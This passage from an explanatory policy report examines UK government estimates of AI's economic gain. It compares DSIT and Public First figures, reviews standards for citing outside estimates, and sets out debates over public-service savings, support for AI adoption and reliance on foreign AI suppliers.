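Adding the £7.7 billion to the £117 billion would also be a mistake. If training works, it does so largely by helping firms use AI well, and the OECD's scenarios already count those gains. The training is better seen as something that might help bring about the medium scenario.

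Even the lower results could justify the programme, because online courses are cheap to provide and industry partners supply most of them. An extra £1.3 billion a year would be a good return on a few hundred million pounds. But nobody yet knows whether the gain per trainee differs from zero.

### Standards for using outside estimates

Governments have to use outside research because officials can't study everything themselves, so they have to decide how much to check a number before ministers repeat it.

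The Aqua Book, the Treasury's guidance on analysis in government, calls for analysis that is repeatable, independent, objective and clear about its uncertainty. The £400 billion estimate does badly on these criteria because Public First published neither a range nor its inputs. DSIT's estimate does much better. But the Aqua Book is mainly for officials who produce or commission analysis, whereas Google commissioned Public First's report and an outside adviser put the figure in the action plan. When Spencer asked for the evidence, Narayan's answer on the UK Parliament website cited the published report and mentioned no official check of it.

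Budget figures face closer scrutiny than the £400 billion figure did. In October 2026 the OBR refused to certify the cost of one measure because the Treasury had made small changes to it after a deadline, although the OBR had no concerns about the method. It also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers. The £400 billion figure appeared in government documents for 21 months before a minister explained in Parliament where it had come from.

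Applying Budget standards to every number in a speech would be excessive, but a sensible minimum would be to name the funder beside the figure, say whether it covers one year or several, and give any official estimate that differs. The government didn't do all of this in June 2026 either. Its press release on AI adoption promoted a BCG report as "showing that, done right, AI adoption could add up to £1 trillion". On the same day, it published a policy paper with its own range of £55–140 billion. The press release gave the ten-year period, but a reader of both documents could easily have missed that BCG's figure implies a smaller gain in 2030 than the government's central estimate.

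### What people conclude from a smaller or slower gain

Each of the views below leads to a different use of the lower figure. Most of the people who hold them weren't responding to Narayan's answer, and some wrote before it.

#### More scrutiny of spending and savings

The lower figure is a reason for the government to be more careful about counting on AI to make public services cheaper. Before the October Budget, Harvey-Rich wrote in the IFS's *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* that there might be a temptation to look for further efficiency savings, but argued that the priority should be to deliver the ambitious plans departments already had.

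The IFS had measured that ambition a year earlier. Healthcare Management's *Public service plans dependent on big productivity gains, says IFS* reports that the government's plans implied public service productivity growth of 1.0% a year between 2025–26 and 2028–29. Such growth averaged 0.7% a year between 2009 and 2019, and only 0.2% between 1997 and 2019. More than half of the planned improvement was in the NHS.

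The IFS's concern covers every kind of efficiency, but how much AI might help depends heavily on which estimate is used. Public services need an extra 0.3 points a year to go from 0.7% to 1.0%. If they gain as much from AI as the rest of the economy does, DSIT's medium path would supply about 0.4 points a year between 2025 and 2028, more than enough. If the OBR's contribution rises steadily to 0.2 points in 2030, it would supply less than 0.1 points a year over the same period, and most of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere. A department that bases its savings on DSIT's figure is therefore taking a much bigger risk than the Treasury takes with its own forecast.

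Higher productivity doesn't automatically save the government money. If AI writes up a doctor's notes and frees half an hour a day, the hospital can treat more patients, but it still pays the doctor the same salary. Patients benefit, and the statistics may show higher productivity, but borrowing falls only if the hospital employs fewer people than it would have done otherwise. The January progress update reported that AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. That is a sign of adoption, but it doesn't measure how much money, if any, the NHS has saved.

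The most solid lesson of the revision seems to be that departments shouldn't spend savings from AI before they have made them, whether or not AI disappoints.

#### More help with adoption

The government and BCG draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that slow adoption makes policy more important. When it announced more than £200 million of support in June 2026, the government argued that many firms and people want to use AI but lack the tools, support or confidence, and that this holds back growth. The money included £100 million to match British firms with British AI suppliers. BCG (2026) calls UK business adoption "too narrow", because it is confined to the largest and most productive firms, and "too shallow", because many adopters don't use AI in the right way.

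On paper, such a package could pay for itself with a very small rise in adoption. In DSIT's medium scenario, each percentage point of adoption in 2030 is worth about £6 billion of output that year. A £200 million package would recover its cost in one year if it persuaded one more firm in 3,000 to put AI into its core work, raising adoption by 0.03 points.

But if adopting AI is so profitable, why do firms need public money to do it? Some may not know what the tools can do, or may hesitate to train staff who could then leave for a competitor. In those cases, public support can produce gains that firms wouldn't have achieved alone. A subsidy would help less where firms are poorly managed or have correctly concluded that AI isn't yet much use to them. The June announcement doesn't estimate how many firms will adopt AI because of the package, so it is unclear which of these groups the package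 will mostly reach.

When the expected gain was £400 billion, ministers used its size to justify action. Now that the estimate is lower, they justify the same action by pointing to slow adoption. If both high and low estimates support a policy, the estimates aren't really evidence for it. The government would have a stronger case if it said in advance what result would persuade it to end the policy, such as no difference in adoption between firms that got support and similar firms that didn't.

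The argument is also weaker for infrastructure than for skills. The UK government reported that the AI Growth Zones had generated £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, or nearly £1.9 million per job. Data centres employ few people for their cost because most of the money goes on buildings, chips and power connections. A new data centre in Wales won't help a Cardiff law firm where nobody knows how to use AI, since the firm could already use models running in Ireland or the United States. More computing power helps researchers and AI developers more, because their work depends directly on having enough of it.

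#### Keeping more of the gain in Britain

Others care less about the size of the gain than about who receives it. In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wrote to Narayan that the UK risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" instead of a country that can shape the technology. The council called for a national plan that identifies where Britain needs its own capability and where it can rely on others, according to *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026). It also recommended putting one official in charge of coordinating investment, and testing British models in public services while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

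The founder of GOV.UK, the government's website, gave a similar warning in September (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). Narayan seems to agree, at least in part. When the Treasury announced its October package, he said Britain couldn't afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

Suppose a British law firm uses AI to do £100,000 more work a year with the same staff, and pays an American company £20,000 for the software. British GVA rises by £80,000, because the software is an imported input. If a British company supplied the software from a British data centre, GVA would rise by nearly the full £100,000. Foreign supply reduces the gain by up to a fifth in this example, but buying the software is still well worth it. Britain has imported most of its computers for decades and became more productive by using them.

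The share that goes abroad could grow if suppliers raised their prices. In the IMF economists' model, a 25% rise in the cost of foreign AI removed most of the five-year gain in UK output. That result depends heavily on how the model treats investment, but it suggests that the main problem with depending on foreign AI is weak bargaining power. A country with several suppliers is in a much better position than one with a single supplier, even if all of them are foreign. This supports the council's advice to be selective about what to build at home.

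DSIT's estimate is little help in judging how much British households and the Treasury would gain from AI, because the OECD's formula doesn't subtract what firms pay for AI. The estimate also measures output produced in Britain, and some of the profits from that output go to foreign owners. The OBR lists AI gains that go offshore, or to parts of the economy that are hard to tax, among the risks to the public finances. The £120 billion could therefore be worth less to British households and the Treasury than a smaller sum earned by British workers.

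The government's spending shows how hard it will be to reduce this dependence. The £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund is 0.3% of the £20 billion that technology executives want for "sovereign AI", according to a City AM headline. The new biosecurity laboratory is part of a package that HM Treasury says will cut dependence on other countries, but it will run partly on up to £200 million of AI credits from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.
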